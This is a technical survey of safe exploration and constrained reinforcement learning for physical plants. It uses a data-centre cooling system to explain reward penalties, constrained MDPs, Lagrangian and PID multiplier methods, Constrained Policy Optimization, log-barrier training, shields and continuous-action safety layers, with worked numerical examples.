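# Safe exploration and constrained reinforcement learning in physical and industrial systems

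## Why learning by trial and error can damage a machine

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by acting on it and tracking how well each action turned out. Researchers have applied it to robots, polymerisation reactors, distillation columns and the cooling of buildings. Safe exploration is the problem of letting such a program learn without doing harm in the process. Constrained reinforcement learning methods give the program explicit limits to stay within while it pursues its main objective. Neither matters much in a video game, because losing does no damage and the next game starts at once, but a mistake in a physical cooling system can burn out a compressor.

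### The learning loop and an example plant

At each time step, the controller reads the state, meaning the measurements that describe the plant, and chooses an action. It then receives the next state and a reward, a single number that scores the result. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to raise the expected return. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of return as the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Each r is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

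A cooling plant for a room full of servers, for example, has several chillers (machines that produce cold water) and must keep the air entering the servers under 27 °C. Every five minutes, the controller reads the temperatures, the server load and the weather, then decides how many chillers to run and how cold their water should be. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a simulated plant of this kind, ranks the number of chillers as the most important decision because chillers draw the most power. The reward could be the negative of the electricity used in those five minutes. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a kilowatt-hour used an hour from now counts for 89% as much as one used now, and a kilowatt-hour used tomorrow counts for about 6%.

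Learned controllers have also run on live cooling equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments at two sites. The experiments grew out of Google's work on its own data centres, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count that earlier Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning.

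### Why the controller has to explore

At the start, the controller cannot predict whether running two chillers with very cold water uses less power than running three with milder water. It can only compare settings it has data on. If it always picks the setting that currently looks best, it never collects data on the others and may never correct an early mistake. So it must sometimes explore, that is, try actions whose results are uncertain.

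The simplest exploration method is epsilon-greedy, in which the controller takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*). On the cooling plant, a controller that makes one decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. With ε at 5%, about 14 of them are random. Most will do no harm beyond wasting some power, for example by running an extra chiller for five minutes. But suppose that 1% of the random actions trip a chiller (set off its automatic shutdown), perhaps by restarting a compressor too soon after it stopped. That gives 0.144 trips a day, or about one a week. Few plant managers would accept that many from a controller meant to lower the electricity bill.

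Cutting ε to 1% lengthens the interval to about five weeks but leaves the learner with fewer than three experiments a day. The harm and the learning come from the same actions, so reducing the harm this way also reduces the learning.

Other exploration methods change the pattern of experiments without removing the problem. Many neural-network controllers draw each setting from a bell curve around a preferred value, so their experiments are smaller but happen at every step. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration methods ignore the risk of an action, and that epsilon-greedy could crash a learning helicopter repeatedly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that more sophisticated exploration, which follows one plan over a long stretch, could do more damage than isolated random moves. In the cooling plant,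 for example, the cold water already in the pipes can make up for one bad five-minute decision, but not for a whole afternoon with one chiller too few.

### What industry uses instead

Industrial plants already have controllers that do not learn by trial and error. PID control, the standard feedback rule, adds up three terms based on the error, which is the difference between a measurement and its target: the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. Each is multiplied by a weight that an engineer has tuned. If the air is at 26 °C and the target is 24 °C, the first term increases cooling at once. The second keeps adding cooling while the gap remains, and the third reduces cooling when the temperature is already falling fast.

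Every five minutes, model-predictive control (MPC) would take fresh measurements and use a model of the building to predict the next few hours under different chiller schedules. It would rule out the schedules predicted to take the air above 27 °C, choose the cheapest of the rest, and carry out only the first step of that schedule before planning again.

Neither PID control nor MPC needs random moves in normal operation. Control engineers do sometimes disturb a process on purpose to learn how it behaves, and Bloor and colleagues compare this practice to exploration. Both methods have weaknesses that make reinforcement learning attractive. PID control depends on good tuning, which is hard on a complex plant or one that changes over time. MPC needs a usable model and enough computing time to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A trained policy needs no manual tuning or step-by-step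 optimisation. But it lacks MPC's explicit handling of limits, and the ordinary return, which contains only reward, does not forbid 28 °C.

### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

The obvious fix, which practitioners use, is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) ranks the limits on a university's chillers by seriousness. The controller receives a large negative reward until it has met each hard limit in turn. Electricity use ranks last, and a smaller term discourages frequent switching.

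An agent learns nothing from a penalty until the harm has happened. García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, and that one way of learning the probability of disaster requires repeated disasters, such as several crashed helicopters or bankrupt companies. On the cooling plant, the weekly trips would be the training data. A single trip would not teach the agent much if the same action is harmless on most days.

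Savings can also outweigh a finite penalty. Suppose running one chiller fewer saves $2 of electricity per step but carries a 1-in-10,000 chance per step of a trip. If the designer sets the penalty for a trip at $10,000, the expected penalty is only $1 per step. A learner that correctly maximizes return will therefore run one chiller fewer at every step, and the plant will trip about once every 35 days. A penalty above $20,000 would reverse the choice, but the designer cannot calculate that figure without already knowing how likely a trip is.

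The designer cannot simply set an enormous penalty either. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes how, for a robot reaching around obstacles, low collision penalties lead to reckless movement and high ones discourage exploration. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) makes the same point and recommends stating the limit separately from the reward.

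A penalty in the reward function can sometimes be enough to make a learner avoid failure. *ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should look for a better reward function before adding a second signal for harm, and proposes a penalty that the learner works out from its own value estimates. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough in systems without randomness where failure, once unavoidable, occurs within some maximum number of steps. Above a certain penalty, every optimal policy for such a system avoids failure wherever possible, and raising the penalty further does not harm the policy's performance.

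That threshold is hard to find. It depends on how the plant behaves, which is often unknown, and it contains the factor 1/γᵀ. With γ at 0.9 and failure at most an hour away (12 steps), the factor is about 3.5. If a slow fault such as an emptying cold-water tank takes six hours to cause a failure (72 steps), the factor is close to 2,000. The theorem also describes the optimal policy, which the learner reaches only once training has succeeded. Massiani and colleagues state that learning safely is not their subject.

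They also show that the result no longer holds when the designer accepts a little risk. In their example, a controller can take one action that earns nothing or another that earns a reward and then causes failure. The designer permits the second action one time in ten. The best policy always takes the harmful action if the penalty for failure is below a certain threshold, and never takes it if the penalty is above. At the threshold, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, including always failing, so no penalty makes the one-in-ten policy the designer wanted score better than all the others.

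### During learning or after it, on average or always

Much disagreement about whether a method is "safe" comes from two distinctions that Bloor and colleagues set out for process plants.

Failures can occur during training or after it. A policy that is faultless when training ends may have tripped fifty chillers during training. Training can also pass without incident because an operator is watching and the weather is mild, and the finished policy then fails on the first hot day.

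Limits also differ in strictness. A designer can define a cost, a number that measures harm at each step and is separate from the reward, and require only that its expected total stay under a set limit. The standard theory, the constrained Markov decision process, uses this kind of limit, called an average-cost limit. A hard limit must hold at every step of every run. Suppose the cost is 1 for each five-minute step above 27 °C, and the limit is an average of one such step a day. A controller that keeps the room cool for 29 days and overheats it for two and a half hours on the thirtieth meets the average-cost limit, with 30 steps in 30 days, but would break a hard limit of 27 °C.

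Bloor and colleagues judge that process plants typically need hard limits both during and after training, while the standard constrained methods mostly provide limits that hold on average, and only for the finished policy. Hard limits are probably necessary for pressures and temperatures that can destroy equipment, but it is less clear that everything an operator cares about needs them. Starting and stopping chillers wears the machines gradually, for example, so a cap on the average number of starts may be what the operator wants.

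### Harm that cannot be undone

Learning by trial and error assumes that the machine can try again after a failure. Part of the theory explicitly assumes that the system can get from any state to any other, but García and Fernández object that this is false in many risky settings, such as when a robot helicopter crashes and cannot recover on its own. Kushwaha and colleagues give a smaller, more typical example, a robot arm whose hardware can be permanently damaged if a joint exceeds its torque limit even once. Keeping the average torque below the limit would not prevent this. Damage also undermines the learning itself, because data collected before the accident no longer describe the machine accurately.

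A plant can be certain to break a limit while all its readings are still within bounds. For example, inlet air may be at 26 °C, within its limit, while server load is rising and the standby chiller needs fifteen minutes to start. By then, no available action can keep the temperature within the limit, so a controller that checks only the current temperature will act too late. The controller needs the safe set, the states from which it is known to be able to stay within its limits. Massiani and colleagues define the largest such set as the states from which some policy avoids failure for all time. Computing it requires knowledge of how the plant responds, which a new learner does not yet have.

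### The five answers

In 2015, García and Fernández defined the field broadly, to cover safety during learning, during deployment or both, and sorted existing methods into those that change the objective and those that change the exploration. They had already used the phrase "safe exploration" in the title of *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration among the practical problems of AI safety, with industrial control as one example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for harm that arises from the learning process.

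"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) acknowledges that projects can often rely on hard-coded rules, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. A single cooling plant may come close to meeting those conditions, but a power grid does not. In either case, some knowledge has to come from outside the learner. García and Fernández argue that a learner that starts with no knowledge cannot avoid every dangerous state.

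Five main approaches reduce the risk that a learner will damage a machine. The first builds a limit into the learning objective, so the learner seeks the highest reward among policies whose expected cost stays under that limit. The second places a safety filter between the policy and the machine to check each proposed action and change or replace it if it appears unsafe. The third starts with settings that operators already know to be safe and widens the range as data come in. The fourth keeps trial and error off the machine by training in a simulator or from recorded data. The fifth adds protection that is independent of the learner, such as interlocks that block an action or shut equipment down regardless of the controller's commands, and a proven fallback controller that can take over. A single plant can use several of these approaches at once.

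## Building the limit into the learning problem: constrained Markov decision processes

Engineers can often specify a limit more easily than a penalty, which is the reason for building the limit into the learning problem. The operator of a cooling plant can usually say how much overheating is acceptable, because the servers' warranty or a customer contract gives a figure. To set a penalty in the reward, the operator would also have to know how many dollars of electricity it is worth spending to avoid one overheated time step, and few do.

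The range of penalties that work can be narrow. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1 unit of reward per unit of cost, the robot pursued reward and incurred enormous costs, but with a penalty of 5 it avoided cost and never learned to earn any reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, explain that, in general, no simple relation links the weight on a cost to the amount of cost that the trained policy incurs, so finding good weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. The right weight also depends on the units of reward. If the designer measures reward in cents instead of dollars, the weight must be 100 times larger, whereas a limit of one overheated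 step a day stays the same.

The argument is weaker when there is no known limit to start from. For example, the tolerable number of compressor starts per month may be as much of a guess as the price of one start.

### The formal definition

The standard theory comes from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward r(s,a), a discount factor γ, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s,a) at each step and a limit d. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π, and let J_C(π) be its expected discounted cost, the average over many runs of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …. The problem is then:

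maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A plant can have several costs, each with its own limit. A designer can also limit the chance of failure by setting a cost of 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that J_C(π) is then essentially the discounted probability of failure.

Discounting affects the choice of d. With γ at 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 100. To allow one overheated step out of the 288 in a day, the designer would set d to 100/288, or about 0.35. But because later steps count for less, a policy could meet this limit by delaying its violations.

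### Solving a small problem exactly

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the plant has few states, a linear programme can solve the problem exactly. A linear programme is an optimisation in which the objective and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are not the policy's action probabilities but the numbers x(s,a), each of which is the discounted share of time that the controller spends in state s taking action a. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares:

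J(π) = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − γ) and J_C(π) = Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) / (1 − γ).

The programme maximises J subject to J_C ≤ d. It also needs a balance condition, so that the shares describe something the plant can actually do:

Σₐ x(s,a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′).

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The time spent in a state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Once the programme has found the best shares, the policy chooses action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the total of x over all actions in that state.

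This rarely works for a real plant, even when the model is good. Dividing air temperature, server load and outdoor temperature into 20 levels each, with ten possible actions, gives 80,000 unknowns. Adding two more measurements with 20 levels each raises that to 32 million.

The linear programme shows why the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose policy A earns a return of 100 at a cost of 40, policy B earns 60 at a cost of 10, and the limit is 25. A exceeds the limit, while B leaves 15 units of permitted cost unused. A controller that tosses a fair coin before each run, then follows A or B throughout, has an expected return of 80 and an expected cost of exactly 25. If A and B are the only non-random policies available, no policy within the limit has a higher expected return. A single limit is enough to require randomising here, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate random policies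 with problems that have several limits.

A policy that randomises at every step can achieve the same averages. Simply averaging the action probabilities of A and B in each state will not generally produce this policy, because A and B visit different states. The weights have to reflect how often each policy visits that state.

Half of the coin-toss runs still cost 40, which only an average-cost limit would allow.

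### The Lagrangian method

For larger problems, the usual approach turns the limit back into a penalty but lets the algorithm find the size of the penalty. The penalty per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. For a given λ, each policy has the score

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

In the example, A scores 100 − 15λ and B scores 60 + 15λ. They tie at a score of 80 when λ is 4/3, with A scoring higher below that value and B above it. This value of λ also measures how much return a looser limit would add. If the operator raised the limit from 25 to 26, the controller could use A slightly more often, and the best available return would rise by 4/3.

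The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost J_C.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, using r − λc as the reward.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with zero if that is negative. The constant α sets how fast the multiplier moves.

The penalty therefore grows while the policy is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. The method is popular in large part because its second step can use almost any existing learning algorithm.

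Suppose that α is 0.04, λ starts at zero, and the learner finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. It picks A in the first three rounds. A is 15 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.6 each time and reaches 1.8. B then scores higher, so the learner picks B. B is 15 under the limit, so λ falls back to 1.2 and the learner returns to A. From then on, it alternates between A and B. These alternating rounds average to the right answer, a return of 80 at a cost of 25, but none of them uses the right policy, and every other round breaks the limit.

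### Does a suitable multiplier always exist?

For any λ, the second term of L does not lower the score of a policy that meets the limit, so the highest score is at least as high as the best return available within the limit. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the constrained return, and the dual problem is to find the λ that makes this bound lowest. In the example, the lowest bound is 80, which equals the return of the best mixture. In many optimisation problems, the lowest bound stays above the true optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. A gap would be unsurprising here, since a policy's return is not a concave function of its action probabilities.

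Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof generalises the coin toss. Given the best policy for a limit of 10 and the best policy for a limit of 40, some single policy has visit frequencies exactly halfway between theirs, so it earns the average of their returns at a cost of at most 25. A plot of the best return against the limit therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and a standard theorem then gives a zero gap.

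That result covers all possible policies. For a neural network that can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error ε in every state, the bound on the loss is proportional to ε/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.01, γ is 0.99, reward and cost never exceed 1 per step, and the multiplier is 4/3, the loss is at most about 2.3, on a scale where the maximum return is 100. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in common use are less flexible than this, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread. A bell curve, for example, cannot split its probability between running two chillers and running four without also giving some to running three.

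Their convergence proof also assumes that each round of learning gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for the current penalty, which is hard to check with a neural network. They tested the algorithm on a small grid where the shortest route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, and required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished with exact maximisation in each round. With a single learning step per round, it shrank more slowly and settled near zero, and the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. The agent could not learn the task with the coarsest policies.

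Uncertainty about how the plant behaves can bring back the duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the policy is judged by its worst case. The gap is positive in this example, but disappears when the probability is known exactly. The mixing argument requires each policy to have a single set of visit frequencies, but in an uncertain plant these frequencies vary with the transition probability. The zero-gap theorem may therefore not apply when an engineer wants a limit to hold despite chiller fouling or sensor drift.

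Even when the duality gap is zero, the correct multiplier may not identify the correct policy, just as no penalty could single out the one-in-ten policy in Massiani and colleagues' example. At λ = 4/3, policy A, which breaks the limit, scores as well as the best mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which examines the limitations of learning from weighted rewards, rules out non-convexity as the cause because the gap is zero. The algorithm can find the correct multiplier and still keep switching between policies that are each wrong.

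### Why the cost oscillates, and a remedy from control engineering

With a neural network, the policy changes gradually, so the jumps between A and B become oscillations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these oscillations in terms of industrial control. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it acts like a PID controller with only the accumulated-error (integral) term. It rises while the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost returns to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaks. The penalty is by then too large, so it pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls, and the cost climbs again.

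Convergence proofs generally require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which makes the lag worse. Achiam and colleagues saw this lag with their four-legged robot. A Lagrangian learner stayed close to its limit until about the 350th round of training, when the robot learned to run and the cost spiked before the multiplier could catch up. Starting with a very high multiplier kept a simpler robot within its limit but could cut its return substantially. Achiam and colleagues argue that this would not have prevented the four-legged robot's spike, because the multiplier would have fallen by the time the robot learned to run.

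Stooke and colleagues restore the missing terms. In each round, their algorithm computes the excess Δ = J_C − d, the accumulated excess I (never below zero) and the increase in cost since the previous round, D (zero if the cost fell). It then sets

λ = K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D,

or zero if that is negative. The K's are tuning constants. The table applies this rule to an invented series of costs with a limit of 25, K_I at 0.01, and K_P at either zero or 0.05.

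| Round | Cost | Excess | Accumulated excess | λ, accumulated term only | λ with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 34 | 9 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 28 | 3 | 27 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 24 | −1 | 26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

With the accumulated term alone, the penalty is weakest when the violation is worst, and it stays near its peak after the cost has dropped below the limit. The proportional term strengthens the penalty immediately and eases it as the cost falls. The third term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

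In simulated robot tasks, the proportional term damped most of the oscillation, and the third term removed the remaining overshoot in the example Stooke and colleagues show. A larger K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes from round to round, and the robots earned less reward. To deal with the units problem, the team rescaled the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part. Multiplying all rewards by 10 or by 0.1 then hardly changed training.

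However, *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID multipliers and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. The PID rule takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth trying, but it may not help. It also does not guarantee that any particular policy will meet the limit, since its main terms respond only to violations that have already happened.

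### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which aims to keep every policy during training close to the limit or below it. Measuring a new policy's cost requires running it, so CPO predicts the cost from data that the old policy collected.

The prediction uses the cost advantage of an action, which is how much more future cost the action leads to than the old policy's usual behaviour in the same state. The reward advantage is the equivalent for reward. Each update looks for the new policy with the highest average reward advantage, subject to two conditions:

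- J_C(old) + (average cost advantage of the new policy) / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one ≤ δ

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the policies within δ of the old one form the trust region. CPO needs this second condition because it averages over the states that the old policy visited. The further the new policy departs from the old, the less those states resemble the ones it will visit. CPO also recomputes its multipliers from scratch at every update, so they cannot lag the way a running total does.

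Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how badly an update can break the limit:

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)².

The quantity ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound permits an excess of about 1,400 times ε_C, so an ε_C of only 0.1 allows an excess of 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make training extremely slow.

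*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the method, acknowledges that its own bounds have the same weakness and loosen as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match. It adds that neither its bounds nor CPO's account for errors in estimating costs and advantages from a limited number of runs.

Besides those errors, the working program differs from the theorem because it solves the update only approximately. The bound applies to an exact solution, which takes too much computation for a neural network. The program replaces the reward and cost conditions with linear approximations and the KL condition with a quadratic one, then shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the conditions. If the approximate problem has no solution because the current policy is too far over the limit, the program takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing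 cost.

Achiam and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin. In most of their experiments, they limited the sum of the cost and a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. The margin absorbed almost all of the approximation error. CPO held the cost close to its limit for most of training, while the Lagrangian method repeatedly overshot and undershot it. These experiments are better evidence for CPO than the bound is, though they involve only a handful of simulated robots.

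### Meeting the limit throughout training

The standard guarantees mostly cover only the finished policy. Some theorems instead cover the average cost over all the policies used in training, but that average can meet the limit while individual policies exceed it. The earlier alternation between A and B would meet the limit of 25 on average, even though half of its policies have a cost of 40, and running those policies on a live plant would cause real violations.

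In *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) aim to guarantee that every policy stays within the limit during training. They compare their result with earlier theorems for methods in the same broad family. The table lists the lowest data requirement they report for each kind of guarantee, where ε is the permitted shortfall in return.

| What the guarantee covers | Data needed, order of growth | Extra data to halve ε | Needs a simulator? |
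|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation over training at most ε | 1/ε² | 4 times | Yes |
| Average violation over training zero | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times | No |
| Final policy within the limit | 1/ε¹⁴ | 16,384 times | Yes |
| Every policy within the limit, with high probability | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | No |

The theorems assume different kinds of policy, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The simulator must be able to start from any state and action on demand, which a real plant cannot do.

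Their algorithm, LB-SGD, uses a log barrier. With one limit, it maximises

J(π) + η log(d − J_C(π)),

where η is a small positive constant. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the best policy always stops short. In the example with A and B, an η of 4 gives a mixture with a cost of 22 and a return of 76. An η of 1 gives a cost of 24.25 and a return of 79. The margin costs some return, and the designer can shrink both by reducing η.

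Even with a barrier, one large learning step could cross the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore have the algorithm estimate a cautious lower bound on the remaining margin and limit the size of each step accordingly. As the margin shrinks, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of 1/margin, so halving the margin takes 16 times as many runs.

The safety guarantee depends on three assumptions:

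- The designer has a starting policy that is known to meet every limit with room to spare.
- The policy's action probabilities vary smoothly with the network's parameters.
- Near a limit, some small change in the parameters always moves the policy away from all the nearby limits at once, at no less than a minimum rate.

Without the last of these, the policy could drift so close to the limit that continuing safely would take an enormous number of runs.

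To show that the algorithm also reaches a nearly optimal return, Ni and Kamgarpour further assume that the network is flexible enough and that the policy stays random enough to keep exploring. A common design for choosing among a fixed list of actions violates the exploration assumption as it starts choosing one action almost exclusively, so the designer has to restrict its parameters.

With one limit, the full formula for the data requirement contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)²², which is 10⁴⁴ when γ is 0.99. The formula is a worst-case upper bound, and actual requirements may be far lower, so it can't be used to estimate how long training would take in a plant. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration inherently requires this much data or whether the requirement results from their algorithm and proof.

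Their own experiments used only a small grid world. LB-SGD stayed within its limits there without manual tuning of the step size, which two rival methods needed. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had introduced the algorithm and tested it on simulated robots using a learned model. Errors in that model biased the estimates, but the algorithm still produced safe policies with high returns.

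The requirement for a safe starting policy is less of an obstacle in industry than in robotics research, because a working plant already has a controller that keeps it within bounds. But that controller is usually a PID loop or an MPC program, and the theorem requires a starting policy of the same form as the one being trained. Engineers would first have to train a network to imitate the existing controller and then check that the imitation is also safe.

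*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) addresses early training, when the policy has not yet learned where the limits lie. It makes the policy somewhat safer at every update instead of forcing it inside the limit at once. Each update first solves for an improved policy, ignoring what the network can represent, and guarantees that this solution moves towards the set of policies within the limit. It then trains the network to copy the solution. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* earlier used a similar two-step method, with an approximate bound on the worst violation during training.

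Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set, and report that even their simplest version matches or beats highly tuned alternatives. But policies can still violate the limit before they converge. If each update removed a fifth of the excess, a policy that began at a cost of 40 against a limit of 25 would be at 37 after one update and still above 26 after twelve. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but training on a live plant would mean running every one of those policies while it was over the limit.

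## Checking each action before it is carried out: shields and safety filters

A safety filter checks every proposed action before the plant carries it out, and it applies the limit at every step instead of on average. A policy with random weights gets the same protection as a fully trained one.

The main argument for filters is that they make verification manageable. Proving that a large neural network will never overheat a server room is difficult, and the next training update would invalidate the proof. A filter can stay the same throughout training and only enforces the safety limits, so engineers can verify it once. The learner can then use any algorithm and any reward. A filter also keeps the plant running by substituting a different action, whereas an interlock might shut equipment down.

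### Computing a shield by solving a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted an idea from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The learner must learn which water levels use the least heating energy.

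The engineer first writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The tank's rule has four parts, including these two:

G(level > 0)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The second part requires a valve that closes to stay closed for the next two steps. Software turns the whole rule into an automaton, a diagram whose states record details such as how long the valve has been closed.

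The engineer then supplies an abstract model of the plant, which leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule, such as the heater. The model doesn't need probabilities, but it must cover everything the plant might do. With the valve open, for example, the level can rise by anything from 0 to 2 litres in a second.

The rule and the model define a safety game in which the controller sets the valve and an imaginary opponent picks any water flow the model allows. The controller wins if the rule holds forever. To solve the game, an algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and removes those from which the opponent can force the next state outside the set, whatever the controller does. Removing these may leave other states with no safe way forward, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, which is the safe set for this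 model. A tank at 98 litres whose valve opened one second ago is within its limits but outside the winning region, because the valve must stay open for two more seconds and up to 4 litres could flow in.

The finished shield permits an action only if every next state the model allows is in the winning region. It blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It blocks closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres. Between those levels, only the three-second rule restricts the learner. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no shield could interfere less and still enforce the rule on every plant that fits the model.

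The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions at each step, or it can check the action the learner chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. The second method also works for a finished policy that can't be retrained. When the shield replaces an action during training, the designer has to decide whether to penalize the learner for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option guarantees that the final policy will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

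Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation on two grid worlds, a car driving around a block, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. The reported times to compute a shield were two seconds or less. No shielded learner broke its rule, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On the tank, learners found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to learning. These are small problems, and the grid-world shields used exact models, so the results are weak evidence about plants whose models are approximate.

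Assuming a worst-case opponent can also make a shield too strict to be useful. If any pump might fail at any moment, the opponent can make them all fail at once, and the winning region may be empty. Researchers have therefore developed shields that limit the probability of breaking the rule. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies this approach. Other researchers learn the plant model from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

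### The smallest correction to a continuous action

A list of safe actions works for a valve that is either open or closed, but many industrial control settings, such as the temperature of chilled water, can take any value in a range. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) proposed a safety layer for such settings in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. Data-centre cooling was one of their motivating examples.

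The layer predicts the next value of a limited quantity, such as air temperature, as

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

Here c(s) is the quantity's current value, and a is the list of settings the controller chooses. A small neural network computes g(s), which gives, for each setting, how much a one-unit increase changes the quantity in one step. The network learns from records of single steps (state, action, next state), and the engineer does not need to know what policy produced them.

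Given a proposed action a₀ and a limit C, the layer looks for the closest action that meets the limit:

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to c(s) + gᵀa ≤ C.

If a₀ already meets the limit, it is the answer. Otherwise, the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest path to it from a₀ runs along the direction of g. The answer therefore has the form a = a₀ − λg. Substituting this into c(s) + gᵀa = C gives

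λ = (c(s) + gᵀa₀ − C) / (gᵀg).

Setting λ to zero whenever this is negative covers both cases.

Suppose the controller raises the chilled-water temperature by a degrees, and the layer predicts that the air entering the servers will be 26.4 + 0.5a °C in five minutes. The limit is 27 °C. If the policy proposes a = 2, the prediction is 27.4 °C, which is 0.4 °C too high. Then λ = 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, and the corrected action is 2 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.2, which lowers the predicted temperature to exactly 27 °C.

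This formula assumes that at most one limit binds at a time. When there are several limits, the layer calculates a λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. If a proposed action would overheat the room by setting the water too warm and overpressurise a pipe by running a pump too fast, the formula may fix only one of the two problems. A general optimisation program can handle both, but takes more computation. Dalal and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, since only one obstacle is nearest. It looks weaker for a cooling plant, where temperature, pressure and compressor load can all approach their limits at once in hot weather.

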